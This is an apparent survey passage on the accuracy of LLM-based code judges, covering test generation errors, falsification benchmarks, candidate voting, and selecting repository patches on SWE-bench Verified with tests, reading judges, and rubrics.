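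A judge could make either error with the short `largest` program from the first section. A test on the list [4, 9, 2] would not reveal the program's fault. If the model's test expects −5 for the list [−5, −2], perhaps because the model ignored the signs when comparing the numbers, a corrected version that returns −2 would fail.

### A model of accuracy

Suppose a judge accepts a program only if it passes every test. Let s be the share of correct programs, d the chance that the tests expose a faulty program, and f the chance that they fail a correct one. The judge is right about a correct program with probability 1 − f and about a faulty one with probability d, so

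accuracy = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)d

A third of the programs in USACO-Judge are correct, so a judge that rejected every program would be 67% accurate. If a judge's tests wrongly reject 5% of the correct programs, its accuracy is 72% when they expose 60% of the faulty programs and 58% when they expose 40%. The judge beats always rejecting only if its tests expose more than 52.5% of the faulty programs. Below that rate, most of the programs it accepts are faulty. The tests are still informative at 40%, where balanced accuracy is 67.5%, compared with 50% for always rejecting.

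Errors in expected outputs add up. If each of m tests has a chance e of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then

f = 1 − (1 − e)^m

If errors are independent and e = 2%, a judge that runs 20 tests rejects about a third of correct programs. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because a model that misreads a problem may get most of its tests for that problem wrong. The judge would then reject fewer correct programs overall, but nearly all of those written for the misread problems.

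Wrong expected outputs also make a judge reject faulty programs for the wrong reason. A high d therefore means little unless f is also known, because a test with an arbitrary expected output would reject almost every program, correct or faulty.

### How often expected outputs are wrong

When small models write tests for contest problems, they get the expected output wrong about half the time. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two models write up to three tests per call and compared the models' expected outputs with the outputs of several accepted programs. They counted only inputs on which all the accepted programs agreed.

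| Model | Expected outputs that match, development problems | Expected outputs that match, evaluation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 59% | 50% |

Only 2.5% to 11.5% of calls produced tests that were all correct, partly because some inputs were illegal. If half of the expected outputs are wrong, a judge that requires programs to pass three independent tests will reject 87.5% of correct programs. Even if those tests exposed every faulty program, the judge's accuracy would be 71% when a third of the programs are correct (s = 1/3), only four percentage points better than rejecting everything. Larger models that reason before answering would presumably make fewer of these mistakes.

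The expected output is usually harder to get right than the input. *Nexus* (2025) reports a manual review of faulty tests written by the small model GPT-4.1-nano. On each of seven benchmarks, about 80% or more of the faults were in the expected output, and the rest were in the input. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that about half of the tests that models generate for existing software fail. Among the failing tests that compile, wrong expected outputs are perhaps the main cause.

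*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports a much lower figure, also for existing functions. Of 14,320 generated-test entries, 623 (4.4%) had an expected output that differed from the function's actual output. The total failure rate, which includes empty placeholder tests, was 13.4% for GPT-5.4 and 65.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Code coverage, a common measure of test quality, doesn't detect wrong expected outputs because a line counts as covered once it runs, whatever result the test expects.

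### Tests that copy the program's mistake

The figure may be lower because a model that can read a function can predict what it will return, and a judge may use that prediction as the expected output even when the function is wrong. A judge that reads the faulty `largest` before writing a test might expect 3 for the list [3, 7], because that is what the code returns. The faulty code would then pass the test, and the judge would wrongly accept it.

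*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study of short functions in which the share of faults that tests detected fell from 25% to about 14% when models wrote the tests from faulty code. A judge can reduce this risk by working out the expected output from the problem statement before it reads the program, but then it can't use the code to choose which inputs to try. Tests can favour wrong patches to whole repositories in a similar way, as the next section describes.

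### How often tests miss the fault

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models choose test inputs when they don't have to supply the expected output. It used 500 contest problems from 2024, each with 200 faulty programs by human contestants. In the first task, the model received only the problem. The best model, Qwen3-32B, exposed 50.8% of the faulty programs with one input and 95.7% with 20.

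The next table puts these rates into the accuracy model, with s = 1/3, and adds a hypothetical error rate for the expected outputs.

| Tests per problem | Faulty programs exposed | Accuracy if no expected output is wrong | Accuracy if 2% are wrong | Accuracy if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 67% | 67% | 64% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 88% | 85% | 75% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 95% | 89% | 73% |
| 20 | 95.7% | 97% | 86% | 68% |

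When all the expected outputs are correct, more tests always help. When 2% of them are wrong, accuracy is highest with about ten tests, and when 10% are wrong, with about five. Beyond that, extra tests expose few new faults but keep adding false rejections. Counting the faulty programs that wrong tests reject by accident would raise the accuracy figures by up to five points, without changing which row is best.

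In the second task, the model saw one faulty program and wrote a single input meant to make it fail. Qwen3-32B succeeded 43.8% of the time, while two expert programmers averaged 93.3% on a sample of 20 problems. The model's success rate fell from 52.7% for easy faults to 33.2% for hard ones. Yang and colleagues defined difficulty mainly by how many of the contest's tests a program had passed before failing, so this decline doesn't come from selecting items that models got wrong. Qwen3-32B exposed 52% of programs that return wrong answers but only 21% of those that exceed the time limit.

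Newer models still make both kinds of mistake. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), models had to say whether a rewritten Java program behaved as before and, if not, write a test that showed the difference. Over five attempts, GPT-5.4 made 20 errors on programs whose behaviour had changed, and in half of them it declared the behaviour unchanged. GPT-OSS-20B more often failed to write a test that exposed the change. Seven of its tests didn't compile, and eight ran without exposing it.

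### Can language models falsify?

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) found much lower success rates on faults they had selected to be hard to find. Their benchmark, REFUTE, has 324 wrong programs from contests in 2024 and early 2025. They favoured programs that had passed many tests and removed those that a minute of random testing could break. The model submits code that generates a test input, and the evaluators check that input against a correct solution, as in USACO-Judge.

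| Share of programs broken | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Reading only, with three worked examples | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| Reading only, with the correct solution supplied | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| Running code, up to ten times | 8.6% | 6.8% |

Sinha and colleagues estimated from o3-mini's contest rating that it could solve about 49% of these problems itself. Supplying the correct solution hardly helped, so the main difficulty was finding where the faulty program goes wrong rather than working out what it should return.

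With code to run, R1 found faults in about nine more programs and o3-mini in about six fewer, both differences within sampling error. The models and programs were the same, but the runs with code used more computation and let the model resubmit an input that failed the validity checks. In those runs, R1's illegal or otherwise unusable submissions fell from 45 to none, so running code helped R1 more with writing legal inputs than with finding faults.

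Models have since improved greatly. GPT-5.5 scored 77% on the hard part of UOJ-Bench, as mentioned earlier, and Deng and colleagues report that the open model GLM-5.2 broke 57% of those programs without running code. R1 and o3-mini averaged about 4% on the REFUTE programs that had also passed all their initial tests. The two benchmarks aren't equally hard, though, because only REFUTE excludes programs that random testing can break.

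Here are some of the measured rates in the accuracy model, with s = 1/3 and f assumed to be 5%:

| Model and programs | Faulty programs exposed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, REFUTE | 8.9% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B, one targeted input, Yang and colleagues | 43.8% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Shi and colleagues | 64.8% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5, hard UOJ-Bench | 77.0% | 83% |

The first two would do worse than always rejecting. In all four experiments, as with Arbiter, the evaluators used a correct solution to confirm each counterexample. A judge without a correct solution could have an f well above 5%.

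### Comparing with a slow, simple solution

One remedy is for the judge to compute the expected output, rather than predict it, by writing and running a brute-force solution, which tries every possibility. Sinha and colleagues had models write such a solution and a random input generator. They then ran the brute-force solution and the faulty program on the generated inputs until their outputs differed.

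On average, 35% of these searches ended with a false counterexample, meaning that the faulty program handled the input correctly or the input was illegal. A wrong brute-force solution caused 86% of the false counterexamples, and failed validity checks caused the rest. The searches found a genuine counterexample for only 4% to 8% of the programs, so most of the counterexamples they reported were false. If they produced false counterexamples for correct programs at the same rate, a judge that trusted them would reject about 35% of the correct programs and 40% of the faulty ones, which is barely better than guessing.

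The models' brute-force solutions had similar error rates, perhaps because the errors often came from misreading the problem. Replacing these solutions with the official one raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 4.0% to 15.1% and R1's from 4.0% to 9.9%. Running the brute-force solution on the examples in the problem statement takes little compute and can catch some mistakes before the search begins.

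The method also needs a second program for every problem, and it is poorly suited to finding programs that are too slow only on large inputs.

### Agreement among several candidates

If there are many candidate programs, agreement among them can help identify wrong tests. The idea goes back to *CodeT* (2022), in which a model writes both the programs and the tests. The method runs every program on every test and groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It ranks the groups by how many programs they contain and how many tests they pass, then picks a program from the best group.

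Suppose one of ten tests is wrong. Six correct programs pass the other nine, and one faulty program passes all ten because it makes the same mistake as the wrong test. A judge that requires every test to pass would choose the faulty program. CodeT would choose one of the six, because the size of their group outweighs the one extra test that the faulty program passes.

CodeT assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples and that wrong programs rarely agree with each other. Both assumptions fail when a problem is easy to misread in a particular way. The method also needs a lot of computation. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) used up to 500 generated tests per problem on short exercises, so testing 100 candidates could take 50,000 runs. On longer contest problems, where tests take more computation to generate, it cut the number to 100.

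A judge with only one program to assess can write other candidates itself. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) generates such programs and uses their agreement to discard invalid tests. *DuET* (2026) predicts each test's expected output both by running generated code and by having a model work through pseudocode, then takes a weighted vote.

Checking tests against a single program takes less computation. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini write about 20 tests for each of 124,006 problems, then removed every test that a stronger model's program failed. It also dropped problems with fewer than five tests left, which reduced the set to 87,149 problems. In total, the filter removed about 39% of the tests. The stronger model's program can be wrong too, so the filter probably removed some correct tests, and it keeps tests that share the program's mistakes.

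### Counting votes instead of requiring every test to pass

A judge can also tolerate some failed tests. If each of 20 tests has a 2% chance of being wrong, allowing one failure reduces the chance of rejecting a correct program from 33% to 6%. But the judge then also accepts faulty programs that fail only one test, and these are most likely to be the programs with the subtlest faults.

Best-of-n selection needs no such threshold, because the system can keep the candidate that passes the most tests. A wrong test doesn't affect the ranking if every candidate fails it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* with CodeRM-8B, a model they trained to write tests. The table shows the share of tasks solved when each method chose among 100 programs.

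| Way of choosing | Llama3-8B, HumanEval Plus | GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval Plus | Llama3-8B, LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.6% | 83.0% | 12.0% | 34.8% |
| Reading-only reward model | 62.2% | 83.5% | 13.1% | 36.3% |
| CodeT | 65.3% | 85.3% | 12.6% | 35.1% |
| Votes over CodeRM-8B's tests | 72.0% | 86.4% | 15.2% | 39.2% |

The largest gain was 18 points, for the weaker model on the short exercises of HumanEval Plus. On LiveCodeBench, the gains amounted to only five to seven of 168 tasks. CodeT added almost nothing on that benchmark, probably because correct programs were too rare to form the largest group. The reward model, which judges code without running it, is again a general-purpose model, so it is a weak substitute for a strong reading-only judge.

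Ma and colleagues removed the exercises that no candidate solved and found that, among the rest, more tests helped most on the harder ones. In one setting, however, accuracy fell as they added computation. They suggest that a larger pool of candidate programs contains more wrong ones that happen to pass the tests.

Their error rates show more precisely what voting changes. Each "test" here contains several inputs, and a program passes only if it handles all of them.

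| Test writer | Wrong programs accepted, 1 test → 100 tests | Correct programs rejected, 1 test → 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 13.7% → 20.4% | 46.1% → 30.6% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 11.1% → 17.2% | 34.5% → 26.0% |
| CodeRM-8B | 11.2% → 16.5% | 38.6% → 22.7% |

Voting reduced false rejection but increased false acceptance, so whether it improves accuracy depends on the share of programs that are correct. If a third are correct (s = 1/3), the rates for Llama3.1-70B imply an accuracy of 81% with one test and 80% with 100. If half are correct, 100 tests would be slightly better. These are rough estimates, because no single share of correct programs reproduces all the accuracies that Ma and colleagues report.

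CodeRM-8B's individual tests were less accurate than those of the much larger Llama3.1-70B, but 100 of them together were more accurate. Ma and colleagues suggest that its tests are more varied, so fewer of their mistakes coincide. Liang and colleagues also found that variety helped. Choosing up to three tests from three separate calls to a model raised the share of faulty programs exposed by 6 to 19 percentage points, compared with choosing from the tests produced by one call and altered copies of those tests.

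### Checking that the input is legal

Even with a perfect reference solution, a test can mislead the judge if the task doesn't allow its input. If the task guarantees a list with at least one number, a correct version of `largest` may crash on an empty list, and a judge that tests it with an empty list would wrongly reject the program.

When Liang and colleagues took one accepted program's output as the right answer, altering the generated inputs seemed to expose 11 to 13 points more faulty programs. The gain shrank to about 4 points when they required a second accepted program to agree, and to between 1 and 2.4 points when they also required a third. Two doctoral students examined 300 of the inputs on which accepted programs had disagreed or failed. By the study's weighted estimate, both students considered 94% of such inputs illegal and 4% legal. Discarding every input that causes a disagreement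 therefore removes mostly bad tests, but also a few that expose real faults in accepted programs.

A validator like the one in USACO-Judge checks whether test inputs are legal. A model can write a validator, but it may reject legal inputs or accept illegal ones. Shi and colleagues had a model try to break its own validators with illegal inputs and unusual legal ones, then correct them. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems where checking the input is itself difficult. These validators accepted only 71% of the test inputs in CodeContests, a widely used collection of contest problems.

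Problems with several valid answers need a checker, because comparing each output with a single expected answer rejects correct programs that give a different one. Shi and colleagues refined checkers by testing them on wrong outputs that look right and on valid outputs that differ from the reference. To avoid making a checker worse with outputs that a model had wrongly labeled valid, they used only very small inputs and had a second model review each example.

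## Does running code still help when judging patches to whole repositories?

Running tests helps a judge choose among patches to a repository, especially if the judge also reads the patches. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that tests alone and reading alone improved the choice by about the same amount, and that the two together improved it almost twice as much. Like most experiments on repositories, this one mainly measures how well a judge ranks patches rather than how often its verdicts are right.

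### What changes in a repository

A patch is a set of edits to existing code, usually written to resolve an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. Whether a patch works can depend on code that it doesn't touch. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A patch meant to print the last two digits of a year contains this line:

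```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

For the year 476, Python's built-in `format` function would return "0476", and the line would correctly return "76". But the file defines its own `format` function, which takes a date instead of a number, so the patch crashes. A judge can't detect this from the patch alone. Running a test would expose the crash, and so would searching the file for the definition. Judges of repositories can therefore explore the surrounding code, in addition to reading a patch or running it.

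A test with the right expected output is also harder for a judge to write from an issue than from a contest problem. A contest problem defines the legal inputs and the required output, whereas an issue may describe only one symptom and leave open how the code should behave in related cases.

Running the code also takes more preparation, because an old version of a project may work only with old versions of its libraries. To install past versions of the data library pandas, Jain and colleagues used a script that tries Python 3.7, 3.8 and 3.10 in turn, each with a different version of another library, until one combination works. They describe the process as partly manual and hard to scale.

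The standard benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, avoids this problem by supplying a working environment for each of its 500 issues. A patch resolves an issue if it passes the tests that failed before the official fix and doesn't break tests that already passed. A patch that changes nothing would satisfy the second condition, so passing most of the tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

### Tests, reading and a combination of the two

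Jain and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter coding agent write 26 patches for each issue. At least one patch was correct for 64.4% of the issues, so no method of choosing among the patches could solve more than that. They then built two judges to pick one patch per issue.

The first is a testing agent with 32 billion parameters, trained on 2,203 records of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing tests. It explores the repository, runs code and writes a script with ten tests. The agent ran seven times per issue. A patch's score is the number of generated tests it passes, or zero if another candidate does better on the project's existing tests.

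The second judge has 14 billion parameters and runs nothing. It receives the issue, the patch and the coding agent's record, which contains the agent's thoughts, its commands and their output. Jain and colleagues trained it on 5,700 records, half of them successful, to answer YES or NO. Its score is

r = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer.

The combined method keeps only the n patches with the highest reading scores and adds each one's reading score to the number of tests it passed. Since the reading score is between 0 and 1, it mostly breaks ties. If two patches on the shortlist each pass six tests and have reading scores of 0.3 and 0.8, their totals are 6.3 and 6.8, so the second ranks higher. A patch that passes seven tests would rank above both, but only if its reading score is high enough to make the shortlist.

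| Way of choosing among 26 patches | Issues resolved | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, no selection | 34.4% | 0% |
| Reading the patch only | 37.6% | 11% |
| Reading the patch and the agent's record | 42.8% | 28% |
| Running tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Running tests and reading | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% | 100% |

Tests and reading differed by four or five issues out of 500, so neither method was clearly better. Combining them resolved 7.3 percentage points more issues than tests alone, with a 95% interval of about ±6 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The two judges differ in size and training as well as in whether they run code, and the testing agent used extra computation to write its tests.

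In a separate comparison, more than half of the gain from adding tests came from tests the project already had. Judging patches by reading alone resolved 42.9% of the issues. Adding the existing tests raised this to 47.4%, and adding generated tests as well raised it to 51.0%. Existing tests have an advantage over generated ones because their expected outputs don't have to be guessed. Judges of contest code usually have no existing tests beyond the examples in the problem statement.

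### Tests that cannot tell patches apart

For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished correct patches from wrong ones. Many tests passed even on the original code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Many others failed on the correct fix, mainly because of errors in the tests.

The 20% figure uses a strict definition. A test counts as distinguishing only if some correct patch passes it and every wrong patch fails, or the other way round. A test that all the correct patches pass and 12 of 13 wrong patches fail doesn't count, although it would help in selecting a correct patch. The figure therefore probably understates how informative the tests were.

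Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if at least one wrong patch passes it and every correct patch fails. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for some issues. A toxic test harms selection by giving a wrong patch a point that no correct patch can get. The shortlist offers some protection because a wrong patch with a low reading score never reaches the tests. Removing the shortlist lowered the combined method's result from 51.0% to 49.8%, although a difference of six issues could be due to chance.

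### What the reading judge gets from the agent's record

Jain and colleagues call their second judge "execution-free", but its input includes the results of code that the coding agent ran while writing the patch. Under the definitions used here, it is a judge with supplied output, and only the version given the patch alone is a reading-only judge.

They trained separate versions of the judge on different parts of the record:

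| What the judge sees | Accuracy on single patches | Issues resolved by selection |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Record without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the judge relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, which can mislead it. In one example, the judge accepted a wrong patch and gave the most attention to passages in which the agent wrote that its fix worked. But removing the thoughts lowered the selection score by only 1.4 points, while removing the whole record lowered it by 5.2. Most of the record's benefit therefore seems to come from the agent's commands and their output. That would fit the earlier finding that most judges improve when given execution output, though this experiment doesn't separate the output from the commands.

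### A reading judge that beats tests

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a larger judge of the same kind, with 30 billion parameters, of which three billion are active at a time. It can read records of up to 256,000 tokens. They compared it with the two judges of an earlier system, DeepSWE, one that runs tests and one that only reads. Each judge chose among 32 patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue.

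| Way of choosing | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, no selection | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| DeepSWE, running tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, reading the record | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM, reading the record | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM resolved about seven percentage points more issues than the tests did, but this doesn't show that execution is unnecessary. Much of its advantage seems to come from reading long records, which include the output of the agent's own runs. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of the records, and selecting patches with it resolved 67.4% of the issues. With the full 256,000 tokens, it could score all the records and resolved 74.4%. These figures appear to be for Qwen3-Coder-Max, for which selecting with tests resolved 67.6%. Shum and colleagues didn't combine SWE-RM with tests for selection,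 so their results don't show whether adding tests would improve selection further.

Selection helps less when the candidates are already good. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches for each issue, each written by a different model. The chosen patches resolved 78.2% of the issues. The three models averaged 76.1%, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, resolved 76.8%. A perfect selector would have resolved 84.4%.

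### Why selection results are not accuracies

A judge can reliably select the correct patch from a group and still give wrong verdicts on individual patches. Suppose it scores the correct patch 0.95 and every wrong patch 0.90. It will always select the correct patch, but a developer who accepts every patch scoring above 0.5 will also accept the wrong ones. The 74.6% in the table above also depends on how good the patches are, since Qwen3-Coder-Max would have resolved 67.0% without any judge.

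In *R2E-Gym*, for example, the version of the judge that did not see the agent's thoughts was only 0.8 points more accurate on single patches than the version that saw only the patch, but using it to select patches resolved 3.8 points more issues.

Shum and colleagues therefore report two other measures. The first is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and SWE-RM's AUC was 0.75 to 0.78, depending on which model wrote the patches. The second is calibration error, the average gap between a judge's scores and the share of patches that are correct. If 60% of the patches with a score of 0.9 are correct, the gap is 0.3. SWE-RM's average gap was 0.05 to 0.08.

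Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over the pooled patches for all 500 issues, so a judge can raise its AUC by recognizing easy issues, on which most patches are correct, even if it can't tell correct patches from incorrect ones for the same issue.

Two of Shum and colleagues' early judges improved selection by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095, and one had about three times the calibration error of the other. When the researchers used the two judges as rewards in reinforcement learning, training improved steadily with the better-calibrated judge but collapsed with the other.

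Combining tests with reading also worked well as a reward. A model trained on both test results and SWE-RM's scores resolved 54.8% of the issues, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. A three-point difference on 500 issues could be due to chance, but the combined reward also did best on all four other benchmarks tested. Training on SWE-RM's scores alone improved the model quickly at first but ended with weaker results.

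### Checklists written from the repository

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, used the repository without running the patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the code and writes a checklist, or rubric, for the issue. Its items cover, for example, whether the patch changes the right places, meets the requirements in the issue and leaves the tests alone. Each item has a weight w_i from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads each patch and gives every item a mark s_i of 0 or 1. The patch's score is

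S = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the repository and write tests, with the same 30-turn limit. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved when each method chose among 16 patches.

| Way of choosing | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 reading the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
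| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklists did better than the tests by 7.0 and 5.2 points, with an interval of about ±6 around each difference if the scores are treated as independent. This comparison comes closer than the others to keeping the model fixed, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the checklists and the tests. But only the checklist method had GPT-5 read each patch, and GPT-5 did better than the tests even without a checklist. Raghavendra and colleagues also apparently didn't use the project's existing tests, which had accounted for more than half of what execution added in *R2E-Gym*. A simple combination of checklists and generated tests worked better than either alone, although the paper shows this only in a chart.

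Exploring the repository made the checklists more useful. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them from the issue alone, the share of issues resolved by the selected patches was 4.0 points lower for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points lower for Qwen3-Coder. These checklists contained vague items, such as whether the patch changes the file that implements a feature, while those written after exploring the repository named the file and class.

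### The same model with and without a shell

Ugare and Chandra kept the judge's model fixed and varied whether it could explore the repository through a shell, a program for running commands. The judge had to decide whether each of 200 patches would give the same test results as the official fix, which it could see. Half of the patches were correct. With the shell, the judge could search and read files and run small Python scripts of its own, but it couldn't run the repository's code or tests.

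| How the model judged | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, from the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One reply, with the changed files added | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| With a shell | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| With a shell and a structured template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

The shell alone raised accuracy by 4.5 points for Sonnet and one point for Opus, both within sampling error. The larger gain came from a template that made the judge state what each patch does and trace every relevant test through the code before concluding. The template removed 45% of the errors that Sonnet still made with the shell and 46% of those that Opus still made. It also roughly doubled the number of steps, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Ugare and Chandra didn't test the template without the shell on these patches. When the related task was to find the faulty lines in Java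 programs, the template helped both with and without a shell.

Running the code could prevent some of the remaining errors. The judge sometimes guessed what a library function does from its name because the source code wasn't available, or assumed how a function behaves without following its code to the end.

In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter judge that also sees the official fix. The judge writes questions about the repository, and copies of it answer them using search commands. Its AUC on SWE-bench Verified patches was 0.783 with no questions, 0.810 with four and 0.796 with six, so part of the gain may be chance. On the same patches, the reading judge from *R2E-Gym* scored 0.643 and GPT-5.4 without extra training scored 0.759.

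Both experiments measure the benefit of exploring a repository, not of running its code. Zeng, Shi and colleagues provide some evidence on running code, but for writing patches rather than judging them. They had four models resolve issues with and without being able to run the project's code and tests. Without it, the share of issues resolved fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points across three benchmarks, and by three to four points for GPT-5.4, the strongest model. A judge might benefit less, because an agent writing a patch can use each failed test to improve it.

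### What execution costs

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much time a judge saves by not running tests. They compared CodeScaler, a reward model that reads code without running it, with CURE, a method that writes eight tests per problem and runs all eight candidate programs on them. They describe the selection results as comparable. On one benchmark, LiveCodeBench, they report 43.6% for CURE and 41.3% for CodeScaler, apparently for the same candidates.

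CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem and CURE took 3.20, not counting the time to write the programs. CURE took about 2.1 seconds to write tests and 1.1 to run them. Even with tests already available, running them would have taken more than three times as long as scoring the programs with CodeScaler.

These are short, self-contained programs that need no special environment, so the measurement leaves out the work of building one, which is the largest part of running code in a repository. It also leaves out the work of reading a long record or exploring the code, which a judge of patches may have to do. In Zeng, Shi and colleagues' training runs, their exploring judge took about 180 seconds per patch, longer than running the tests in an existing environment. The agent took 2,308 seconds on average to write each patch, so neither way of judging added much to the total time. The tenfold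 saving therefore doesn't carry over to repositories, where avoiding execution mainly saves the work of building the environment.

Writing the tests can also cost far more than running them. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, tests cost $0.499 per issue to write and about $0.001 per patch to run. The checklist cost $0.245 per issue to write and $0.003 per patch to apply. For 16 patches to one issue, the tests cost $0.515 in total and the checklist cost $0.293.

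### Flawed tests behind the labels

All of these results on SWE-bench Verified rely on the benchmark's tests to determine whether a patch is correct. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which also tests judges on SWE-bench patches, states that a "successful" patch is one that passes the tests, not one that a person has found correct. A 2026 OpenAI audit found that many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions. Shum and colleagues had already noted that tests taken from real projects are often too specific or even unrelated to the issue.

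If ten of the 100 patches labeled wrong in Ugare and Chandra's set were correct, a perfect judge would score 95%, only two points above the best result they measured. When judges select among patches, labeling correct patches as wrong makes both the measured scores and the highest possible score too low.

The flaw affects some judges more than others. The existing tests that Jain and colleagues used for selection probably overlap with the tests that decide whether a patch counts as correct. A developer would have those tests too, so using them is legitimate, but where they are wrong, a judge that runs them can reach the same wrong verdict as the label and be scored as correct. Judges trained on test results, such as SWE-RM, may also learn to predict which patches pass the tests instead of which are correct.

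Tests can also be too lenient. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. GPT-5 classified 54% of the checklist's objections as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classified the rest as of little use, for example because the checklist required one particular fix. GPT-5 had also applied the checklists, so it was partly reviewing its own judgments. Humans would need to review the patches to establish how many were wrong.
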